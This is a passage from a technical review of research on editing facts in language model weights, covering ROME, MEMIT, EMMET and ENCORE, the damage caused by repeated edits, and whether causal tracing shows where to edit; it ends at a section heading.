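# What Gopala Anumanchipalli's research on editing language models implies for correcting and controlling them

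## How a fact is edited in a model's weights, and what the Berkeley group set out to test

Knowledge editing, also known as model editing, is the practice of changing a chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model learns facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction of the next word. Some of those facts are wrong from the start and others go out of date, but retraining the model to fix them is expensive. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published two editing methods that became standard. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact at a time, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) changes many at once. Both are locate-then-edit methods, which find a few layers of the network that seem to hold a fact and change weights only in those layers. Reliable edits would give developers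 a direct way to correct a model, and perhaps to remove dangerous knowledge or unwanted behavior. How useful the edits are depends largely on what else they change in the model.

Gopala Anumanchipalli is an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at UC Berkeley who works mainly on speech, including, according to UCSF's *Gopala Anumanchipalli, PhD*, brain-computer interfaces for people who have lost the ability to speak. He is also the senior author of seven papers on knowledge editing from 2024 and 2025, six of them with his PhD student Akshat Gupta as first author:

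- Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that repeated edits cost a model its earlier edits and its ordinary abilities, at first slowly and then all at once.
- Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced ROME's sudden collapses to a discrepancy in its code.
- Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same mathematical objective.
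- Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, found that one batch of 4,096 edits to Llama-3 did worse on most measures than the same edits in smaller batches, one after another.
- Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, built ENCORE, a method that made 10,000 edits without noticeable loss on standard tasks; they later published the work as *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*.
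- Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, measured a steady growth in the size of the edited matrices under every method they tried.
- Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, cut the preparatory computation that editing requires.

A web search and a news search under Anumanchipalli's name found no public statement by him on AI safety or alignment. The closest are short passages on misuse in two papers he co-authored. In the unified-framework paper, Gupta and colleagues warn that malicious actors could insert false or harmful knowledge into a model. They repeat this concern in the ENCORE paper's impact statement and add that responsible use of such research could lead to "ethically aligned LLMs". The experiments concern factual edits, so any view on alignment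 attributed to Anumanchipalli is an interpretation of the results.

### From a sentence to a change in one matrix

An edit starts from a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The ENCORE paper uses the deliberately false example "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore". Malaysia is the subject, "the capital of" is the relation, and Singapore is the new object. The edit should make the model complete the prompt "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore".

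The next step is to choose where in the model to make the edit. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Locate-then-edit methods change the second weight matrix of the feed-forward part, in one layer or a few. Researchers choose the layer by causal tracing, which finds the internal states that carry a fact, or by trying every layer. The edit works at the last token of the subject in the prompt, here the end of "Malaysia".

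ROME treats the chosen matrix as a memory that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. Changing what the matrix returns for Malaysia requires the key that represents the prompt and a value that leads to the new answer.

The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the subject's last token. According to Gupta and colleagues, the editor runs the prompt after each of 50 random prefixes, 2 to 10 tokens long, and averages the resulting vectors. Averaging helps the edit work with other phrasings, but it also makes the key an approximation that may not match the vector any single prompt produces.

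Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction of ordinary training, then finds the value. At this stage it adjusts only the output vector at the chosen spot and leaves all weights alone. It looks for the vector v that minimizes

−(1/N) Σⱼ log P(o\* | xⱼ + p) + D_KL

where p is the prompt, xⱼ is one of the N random prefixes, o\* is the new object, and P is the model's probability for that object when v replaces the layer's normal output. The first term falls as "Singapore" becomes more likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on an unrelated prompt have drifted, and so penalizes values that disturb other things.

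Only now do the weights change, in one calculation. Its goal is what the Berkeley group named the preservation-memorization objective:

minimize ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² subject to Ŵk = v

W₀ is the original matrix and Ŵ the new one; k and v are the key and value of the edited fact. The columns of K₀ are other keys, whose outputs should stay as they were. The double bars denote the norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The expression on the left is the preservation half, and the condition on the right is the memorization half. ROME's solution is Ŵ = W₀ + Δ, with

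Δ = (v − W₀k)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, and C = K₀K₀ᵀ is a square matrix that summarizes the preserved keys. Those keys come from running Wikipedia articles through the model. MEMIT computes about 44 million of them per layer, which takes 36 hours on a single GPU for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues found that fewer than 0.3% of those keys are enough.

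The factor v − W₀k is the gap between the output that the edit needs and the output that the old matrix gives. Dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k, a single number, scales the change so that the edited key yields exactly v. For any other input x, the output moves by

(v − W₀k) · (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit therefore shifts the output for each input x along the same line, by an amount that depends on x's overlap with k. The output is unchanged only when kᵀC⁻¹x is zero.

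Some spillover is unavoidable under this formula. C has an inverse only if the preserved keys span the whole space of possible inputs, which for the model GPT2-XL takes at least 6,400 independent keys. Any change to the weight matrix then alters the output for at least one key that the edit is meant to preserve, so the objective can only keep the total disturbance small.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let W₀ and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so the old memory returns every input unchanged. Let the key be k = (1, 1) and the new value be v = (3, 1).

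The old output for k is (1, 1), so the gap v − W₀k is (2, 0). The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is 2. The update Δ is [[1, 1], [0, 0]], and the new matrix is [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. The table compares this case with a second one, in which the preserved keys lie mostly along the first axis. In the second case, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the new matrix is [[1.2, 1.8], [0, 1]].

| Input | Output before | Output after, C = identity | Output after, C = diagonal (9, 1) |
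|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−0.6, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.8, 1) |

In the first case the edit succeeds and the perpendicular key (1, −1) is unaffected, but (1, 0) now gives (2, 0), even though its only connection to the new fact is a partial overlap with that fact's key. In the second case C protects (1, 0) much better but protects (0, 1) less well, because the side effects are shifted toward directions that the preserved keys rarely use. The mechanism is the same in a real model, but a single edit can be far less disruptive there because the side effects can spread over thousands of dimensions.

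The norm of the matrix also rises in the first case, from 1.41 to 2.45. With v = (0, 0), the same formula would lower it to 1, so an edit doesn't have to raise the norm. Experiments are needed to determine whether real edits raise or lower it.

### One objective behind ROME and MEMIT

MEMIT softens the condition that the edited key must yield exactly v. It minimizes

λ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖ŴK − V‖²

where the columns of K and V are the keys and values of a whole batch of facts, and λ sets how much preservation counts against memorization. The solution is

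Δ = (V − W₀K)Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

For a single fact, the MEMIT update is the ROME update multiplied by s/(s + λ), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the first worked case s is 2, so with λ = 1 MEMIT would make two-thirds of ROME's change, and the edited key would give (2.33, 1) instead of ROME's (3, 1).

MEMIT also spreads its updates over several layers, which had made the two methods look more different than they are. Gupta and colleagues removed that step and compared MEMIT with a corrected version of ROME, editing one layer with each. They used 1,000 deliberately false statements from CounterFact, a standard collection. Both methods had an overall score of 92.34 out of 100 on GPT-J. ROME scored 89.57 and MEMIT 89.51 on GPT2-XL, and ROME scored 91.69 and MEMIT 90.86 on Llama-2-7B.

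One combination was still missing, a method that edits in batches and keeps the exact condition. The group derived it and named it EMMET:

Δ = (V − W₀K)(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

With one fact in the batch, EMMET's formula is the same as ROME's. EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 facts about as well as MEMIT. The group also hoped that EMMET's exact edits would damage the rest of the model less than MEMIT's approximate ones, but when they edited Llama-2-7B in batches of 256 facts, both methods lowered its performance on four language tasks to a similar degree. Gupta and colleagues suspect that exactness brings no benefit because the key is itself only an average, and they conclude that simple methods built on this objective may be close to their limit.

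The algebra also helps explain why EMMET closely matches MEMIT. Inverting KᵀC⁻¹K was numerically unstable, so the group added 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. But Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹ equals (KᵀC⁻¹K + λI)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so the added constant gives the EMMET update exactly the form of the MEMIT update, with 0.1 as λ. The stabilized EMMET therefore no longer enforces exact edits. This strengthens the case that the methods share their limitations, but it makes the experiment a poor test of whether truly exact batch edits would do less harm.

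### What counts as a successful edit

The papers mostly use the same scores, which go back to the original ROME work. Each is a percentage.

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, on the prompt that served for the edit.
- The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on rewordings of that prompt.
- The neighborhood score is the share of related facts about other subjects that the edits leave undisturbed. Gupta and colleagues count such a fact as undisturbed if its own answer is still more probable than the newly inserted one: after the Malaysia edit, "The capital of Thailand is" should still favor Bangkok over Singapore.
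- The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, which a low value on any one of them pulls down sharply.

Generation entropy, a separate measure of variety in word sequences, drops when a model starts to repeat itself.

The standard for success is low. An edit counts in full even if it leaves the new answer at 2% and the old one at 1%, although the model would usually write something else. A model with random probabilities would score near 50, so that score doesn't indicate partial success. Fresh single edits easily meet the standard. In the one-layer test of ROME on GPT-J, the new answer led the old by an average of 99.8 percentage points on the original prompt and about 74 on paraphrases. The margin was much smaller for the neighborhood facts, which scored 82 even though the correct answer led the inserted one by an average of only 14 points.

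An edit's success can also depend on the form of the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues edited facts as question-and-answer pairs and then asked the model to complete a sentence about the same fact, it failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time. After one such edit, GPT2-XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's birth date when asked directly, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in April 1869. The group therefore ran its experiments on CounterFact, whose prompts are unfinished sentences.

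Most earlier studies had applied these scores after one edit. Gupta and colleagues argued that editing is practical only if one model can take thousands of edits, perhaps hundreds of thousands, but the MEMIT paper had already reported a drop in performance after as few as 10 in a row. The Berkeley group set out to edit the same model repeatedly and test, as the edits accumulated, whether new edits still worked, whether earlier ones survived, and whether the model could still do ordinary tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

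## How repeated edits damage a model, and how much of the damage can be prevented

### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

In January 2024 Gupta and colleagues drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and edited them one after another into GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters). No subject appeared twice in a set, so no edit contradicted another. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first. But the neighborhood score fell steadily, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and its performance on four language tasks declined. The group calls this phase "gradual forgetting."

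Then a single edit made the model break down, after about 100 edits in some sets and as many as 1,000 in others. The model lost nearly all its earlier edits, failed the language tasks, and became harder to edit. A sudden loss of old abilities during new training is usually called catastrophic forgetting, and the group called the edit that triggers it a disabling edit.

Disabling edits changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did. On average, they moved the layer 3.339×10⁻⁴ from its original weights, compared with 8.156×10⁻⁷ for a normal edit. When Gupta and colleagues made a disabling edit first, on a fresh model, it still wrecked the model, so accumulated damage from earlier edits could not be the cause. They concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME".

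When the group used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts into GPT-J, again one at a time, the model collapsed only after about 1,400 edits. Until then it forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME, and it kept its task performance. (GPT2-XL did worse, losing the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.) The edit that broke the model did no such harm when it was made first, which suggests that the damage builds up over many edits. The simpler alternatives were no better. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer, for example, left only a handful of earlier edits in place at any time.

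### The coding error behind ROME's sudden collapses

Two months later the group withdrew its verdict on ROME. The published formula uses one key throughout, the average over prompts with random prefixes. Gupta and colleagues found that ROME's released code mixes this average, k, with a second key, k°, which comes from the prompt without any prefix:

Δ = (v − W₀k°)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

In the correct formula the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is positive for any nonzero key. In the mixed version it is kᵀC⁻¹k°, which comes close to zero if k and k° point in sufficiently different directions, and dividing by it then makes the update very large.

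In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, W₀ and C are the identity, k is (1, 1) and v is (3, 1). If the bare prompt gives k° = (1, −0.9), the denominator is 0.1 instead of 2, and the update is [[20, 20], [19, 19]] instead of [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. An unrelated input such as (1, 0) then returns (21, 19). But k° returns exactly (3, 1), so a test on the bare prompt would count the edit as a success. This fits the January study, in which the ROME edits that disabled the model had still inserted their facts successfully.

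Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same error in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In their measurements, the denominator on GPT-J averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 12.78 for normal ones. On GPT2-XL, the averages were 0.04 and 9.60. The numerators differed by at most a factor of about two. The worst of these single edits raised GPT2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000. Editing the same facts with one consistent key never raised perplexity above 71.

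Yang and colleagues also explained why only certain facts trigger the error. In nearly all the collapse cases on these two models, the subject is a single word at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw information from, and its internal vector differs sharply from those of later tokens. A random prefix moves the subject out of the first position, so the averaged key no longer resembles the key computed without a prefix. Llama-3 and several other models avoid the problem because their software puts a special token before every prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, collapses appeared in those models too.

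The Berkeley group's repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, it had an overall score of 80.20, against 57.53 for the original code. Yang and colleagues applied the same correction to their collapse cases. The models stayed intact, but only 5% of the edits succeeded on GPT2-XL and 31% on GPT-J, because the test prompts had no prefix. Success rose to 100% on both models when they put a random prefix in front of the test prompts.

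The repair did not stop the gradual damage either. r-ROME's neighborhood score was 80.62 when the group edited 5,000 facts separately, each into a fresh copy of GPT-J, but 59.52 when it edited the same facts in sequence. The average lead of the correct neighboring answer over the inserted one shrank from 26 percentage points to 0.16. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that task performance still degrades at scale and that the updates keep growing.

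Batching the edits does not solve this. When Yoon and colleagues made 4,096 edits to Llama-3-8B, four batches of 1,024 gave the best balance, although larger batches disturbed neighboring facts less.

### Overfitting and growing weights

In 2025 the group traced the remaining damage to both the search for the value and the change to the matrix, the two stages of an edit.

Gradient descent finds a value that makes the new answer probable, and it continues long after that answer has become the model's most probable one. Gupta and colleagues found that unedited models gave facts learned in pretraining average probabilities of 0.39 (GPT2-XL), 0.52 (Llama-2-7B) and 0.49 (Llama-3-8B). Edited facts had much higher probabilities, at 0.92 to 0.99 with EMMET and 0.65 to 0.77 with MEMIT. The group regards this as overfitting, and suspects that forcing such high probabilities on thousands of facts weakens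 the model's other abilities.

The second problem is that the norms of edited matrices grow, although an update can also shrink a matrix, as the previous section's example showed. In a separate paper, Gupta and colleagues made 2,000 edits with each of four methods, and the norm of the edited matrices rose with all four. Norms also rose during continued pretraining of Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of code and during two kinds of fine-tuning. The group believes growth during training is harmless because all the matrices grow together. Editing enlarges a few layers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

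On Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits in batches of 100 raised the norm of the matrices MEMIT edits to more than ten times its original value. With AlphaEdit, a later variant of MEMIT that confines each update to directions that do not affect the preserved keys, the norm roughly doubled. Both methods edit five of the model's 32 layers.

To see why this matters, consider how a transformer combines its layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the vector that determines the next word is a plain sum:

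h_final = h₀ + Σ aᵢ + Σ mᵢ

h₀ represents the input token, aᵢ is the output of the attention part of layer i, and mᵢ is the output of its feed-forward part, which contains the edited matrix. The model then rescales the sum to a standard size. If a few of the mᵢ become much longer, they largely determine the sum's direction, and rescaling shrinks everything else. For example, if the edited layers and the rest of the model contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length, each contributes 0.71 after the sum is rescaled to length 1. If the edited layers' vector becomes ten times as long, the rest of the model contributes only 0.10.

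The group measured this on Llama-3-8B by adding up the lengths of all the layers' output vectors and computing each layer's share. Layer 8, the last one edited, accounted for about 1% of the total before editing. After 10,000 edits, it accounted for 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's edited layers together accounted for 85%. Vectors can partly cancel, so these shares are not an exact measure of influence on the output.

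Gupta and colleagues call this importance hacking. On their account, the edited layers gain enough influence to override the rest of the model, which makes the edits succeed but drowns out information that other tasks need. According to the norm-growth paper, the later layers also receive unfamiliar input, which is a further source of harm. After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT2-XL, the running total at layer 40 was about half its usual length. Simple classifiers that could tell the unedited model's layers apart almost perfectly began to confuse the layers of the edited model.

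### ENCORE and what it preserves

ENCORE changes MEMIT in two places. It stops the search for a value as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token after every one of the prefixed prompts. It also adds a third term to the objective:

λₚ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖ŴK − V‖² + λₙ‖Ŵ − W₀‖²

The new term penalizes any change to the matrix, whether or not it affects a preserved key. The solution is still a single calculation:

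Δ = (V − W₀K)Kᵀ(λₚC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The only difference from MEMIT is λₙI, which adds equal protection in every direction. It therefore matters most in directions that the preserved keys rarely use, which is where MEMIT's formula concentrates its side effects. In the example with C = diagonal (9, 1) and both constants set to 1, adding λₙI cuts the disturbance to the rarely used input (0, 1) from 0.95 to 0.63. However, it also weakens the edit itself. The output for the edited key needs to move by 2, but it moves by only 0.75, compared with 1.05 under MEMIT.

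The table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits made in batches of 100. In the first four columns, a score of about 50 is chance level. Low entropy means the text is repetitive.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 561 |
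| MEMIT with the norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 | 524 |

After 10,000 edits, MEMIT was no better than chance. The norm penalty accounts for most of the recovery in the edit scores, but on its own it left the generated text as repetitive as before. Adding early stopping fixed the repetition. ENCORE also kept the model's average result on six tasks, including exam questions and sentiment analysis, close to the unedited model's throughout. It took 61% less time per edit than MEMIT.

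The overall score rose less on Llama-2-7B, from 67.9 to 76.0, and barely changed on GPT2-XL, from 74.2 to 74.6. On Llama-3-8B, EMMET with early stopping alone scored 74.4, slightly above ENCORE. ENCORE's ability to preserve task performance is therefore a stronger argument for it than any increase in successful edits.

ENCORE's results also complicate the theory of importance hacking. The method limited norm growth and kept the layers' shares close to those of the original model, yet more of its edits succeeded than MEMIT's. Edits evidently don't need to dominate the rest of the network to work. The results are better evidence that norm growth harms the model than that it makes edits succeed.

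The weak point is the neighborhood score of about 60, which means that the model now prefers the inserted answer to the correct one for about four in ten of the related facts tested. In the group's earlier Llama-3 study, Yoon and colleagues reported about 86 for single edits. The setups differ, since that study edited layer 1 and tested after each edit, while ENCORE changed several layers and made all 10,000 edits before testing. But r-ROME's fall from 81 to 60 on GPT-J, with the same method and facts, suggests that the number of edits explains much of the gap. Stable exam and sentiment scores don't show that a model's other knowledge is intact, because thousands of edits can corrupt facts that those tasks don't test.

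The group made more modest claims in the retitled version, published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, than in the preprint of February 2025. The new abstract, which appears on the ACL Anthology's author page *Gopala Anumanchipalli*, keeps the two causes and the figure of 10,000 edits but omits importance hacking and the claim of editing "without loss of downstream performance". The group now writes that its two changes "substantially mitigate model degradation", which is closer to what the neighborhood scores support.

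### Independent evidence on whether editing now scales

Other groups have since tested repeated editing, and their results range from near-total failure to success with hundreds of thousands of edits. None of the three main studies includes ENCORE, so they test the diagnosis of the damage more than the method.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that the usual tests overstate how well all editing methods work. They took ordinary quiz questions that models had got wrong, edited in the correct answers, and then let the models answer freely. Across six methods, single edits to a Llama-2 chat model succeeded 38.5% of the time, while earlier work had reported about 96%. Many earlier tests fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut its output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides errors that come afterwards. One edited model correctly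 named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, and then kept repeating his name.

Sequential editing did much worse, with an average success rate of about 9% after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Only a form of fine-tuning remained partly usable, at 40%. r-ROME, the repaired version of ROME, scored 0.1% on all three models, and MEMIT scored no more than 0.2%. Yet in the Berkeley study, r-ROME had an efficacy score of 98 after 5,000 edits. The stricter test explains only part of this difference, because r-ROME scored only 3% to 11% even under the older, more lenient scoring. The models and the form of the prompts also differed, and the Berkeley score only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Yang and colleagues also found the opposite effect of batching, with MEMIT doing best when all the edits were in one batch, though it still scored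 below 30% for 1,000 edits.

These figures are strong evidence against using ROME and MEMIT for repeated correction. They are weaker evidence about newer methods, since the study did not include AlphaEdit either. But ENCORE's efficacy of 89 was measured by the same comparison of probabilities, so it does not show how often an edited model would write the new answer.

The most favorable evidence comes from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*. They noticed that the editing methods that keep working through the most edits share a step, which they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, these methods compute the direction in which a layer's output should move to make the new answer more likely. They then subtract the average direction over all edits so far and rescale the result by its usual variation. This removes what the edits have in common, so each update is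 more specific to its own fact and overlaps less with the others. Finally, the methods solve for the weight change with a penalty on its size, much like ENCORE's.

Ma and colleagues' own method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up on a few practice edits, which gives it reliable averages from the start. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard question set, its efficacy was 91%, against 86% for AlphaEdit and 0.1% for MEMIT. On another set, AlphaEdit fell to 6% while StableEdit stayed at 98%. After 500,000 edits, StableEdit still scored 72%. The edited model's results on five language tasks stayed close to the original model's through the 30,000 edits for which they were tracked. Early edits helped later ones because they improved the averages.

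StableEdit scores lower when a question requires the model to use a fact instead of repeating it. On Mistral-7B, its efficacy was 79%, but it scored only 37% on questions that combine several facts, compared with about 30% for a version whose edits had almost no effect. Still, the results show that changing weights many times does not inevitably cause collapse, and they support the Berkeley group's view that the size of the updates needs controlling. It is less clear how elaborate the controls must be. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026) shows that sequential editing can be formally equivalent to making all the edits at once, and attributes AlphaEdit's stability to this equivalence rather than to complex constraints.

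O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied ordinary training instead of locate-then-edit methods. They taught the small model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. When the training data for each fact was one statement repeated in two formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while changing the earlier fact's own training made no clear difference. Training on repeated statements also changed the weights more, so part of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller updates.

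Even with varied examples, accuracy on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after only twenty facts. This shows that repeated changes can also damage a model when they are made with methods other than ROME and its relatives. It doesn't contradict the long runs of StableEdit, which uses a different kind of update.

O'Neill and colleagues also looked at facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any question. For those taught by repetition, a typical statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it. The earlier facts had left a lasting trace in the weights, but newer ones had replaced them in the model's answers. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

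## Whether finding where a fact is stored shows where to edit it

Every locate-then-edit method requires choosing which layers to change. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layers for ROME and MEMIT, assuming that the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that it fails.

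### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves its internal vectors at every token and layer. In this example the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.923.
2. In the noisy run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of Seattle falls to 0.001.
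3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back a saved vector at one token and layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If restoring one vector raised the probability of Seattle to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the model carries information about the answer. In practice, researchers restore several neighboring layers at once. Hase and colleagues, for example, restored the feed-forward outputs of five layers.

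Averaged over many facts, the effects are large at the subject's last token, in the early-to-middle layers. That average is why ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default.

### The test on 652 facts

Individual facts often depart from the average. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the tracing effect for many of them peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

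They used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, separately at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. This is a stricter measure than whether the new answer became more probable than the old one. At layer 6, the average score was 99%, and its correlation with the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to do slightly worse on facts that tracing placed more strongly at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

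ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the last layer's failure, and tracing had little left to explain. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, but tracing added only 2.4 percentage points there. It also added almost nothing for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link should have been easiest to see.

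Hase and colleagues then varied the task to test whether tracing was more useful for other kinds of edit. They tried five versions with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table uses their example, that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. The last column gives the largest gain in explained variance from tracing under any of the four methods.

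| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

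Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and has little practical use. Tracing gave almost no help with erasure, the task closest to removing harmful knowledge.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change will best alter the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, which is a good position for edits. Their evidence comes from short English prompts about simple facts and from two models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, that were already old by 2023. They warn that results may differ for larger models, other kinds of knowledge and other localization methods.

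### Choosing the layer by trial

The Berkeley group took this result as a reason to choose layers by experiment. In their Llama-3 study, Yoon and colleagues cited Hase's paper and then tried every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. At each layer they made 1,000 separate edits, tested the model after each edit with only that fact changed, and compared the overall scores. Layer 1 (counting from 0) was best, with an efficacy score of 100 and a paraphrase score of 98 for both ROME and MEMIT. Layer 1 was also best for Llama-2, although Yao and colleagues had recommended layer 5 for that model in 2023.

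A sweep of this kind finds the best layer for one edit, which may not be the best for thousands. The best layer also depends on what the researcher measures. When Hase and colleagues checked how far an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, later layers tended to do better than early ones, the reverse of the pattern on their other measures. In the Berkeley group's own ENCORE paper, the MEMIT and AlphaEdit runs on Llama-3 that Gupta and colleagues analyze change layers 4 to 8 rather than layer 1.

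Causal tracing remains in use. *Moir* (2026), for example, describes an editing method that changes the six consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect. Recent comparisons give mixed support for the practice:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across the layers of one model, LLaDA (correlation 0.98), but much less so in another, Dream (0.33).
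- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares traced layers with a model's last three. The traced layers did better on a detailed test of generalization (75.0 against 70.9) but worse on the matching test of side effects (17.4 against 19.8).
- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients to choose the layer for r-ROME, the Berkeley group's repaired version of ROME. This improved the overall score by an average of 8.69% over random layers.

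The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase's result. The correlation is across layers, while Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of a particular fact predicts where to edit that fact. Tracing can therefore identify a generally good region of a model without helping to choose a layer for each fact.

### Two separate problems, and a possible link

Hase's result and the Berkeley results are different reasons to doubt locate-then-edit methods. Hase and colleagues showed that a single edit can succeed in a layer where tracing does not find the fact. The Berkeley group showed that many edits damage the rest of the model. Neither result implies the other. Knowing exactly where facts are stored would not stop MEMIT's matrices from growing, and a method could still work after 500,000 edits without relying on causal tracing.

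Hase and colleagues left open how an edit to one layer can override information that the model builds up in others, and this question may provide a link. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They would find this surprising, since each layer depends on the right input from those before it, and swapping layers badly damages a model.

Importance hacking, the Berkeley group's term for edited layers outweighing the rest of the model, is another possible answer. If an edited layer's output were large enough, it could outweigh the old fact without replacing it. This is an inference, and the evidence for it comes from a very different setting. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect after 10,000 edits, averaged over 30,000 examples of Wikipedia text. Hase and colleagues made single edits, which are unlikely to enlarge a layer's output on unrelated text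 by much. A single edit could still produce an unusually large output for its own prompt, though ENCORE's results suggest that some edits work without one.

Researchers could test this idea directly by making single edits at layers near to and far from a fact's tracing peak. Before and after each edit, they would measure the edited layer's share of the running total at the subject's last token, where the edit acts. They would then shrink that layer's output to its original length, keep its new direction, and check whether the model still gave the new answer. If the edit stopped working, especially far from the tracing peak, size would be a likely explanation for the override. If it kept working, the new direction would be enough to produce the new answer, and importance hacking would not explain Hase's result.

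### Whether location matters more for removing knowledge

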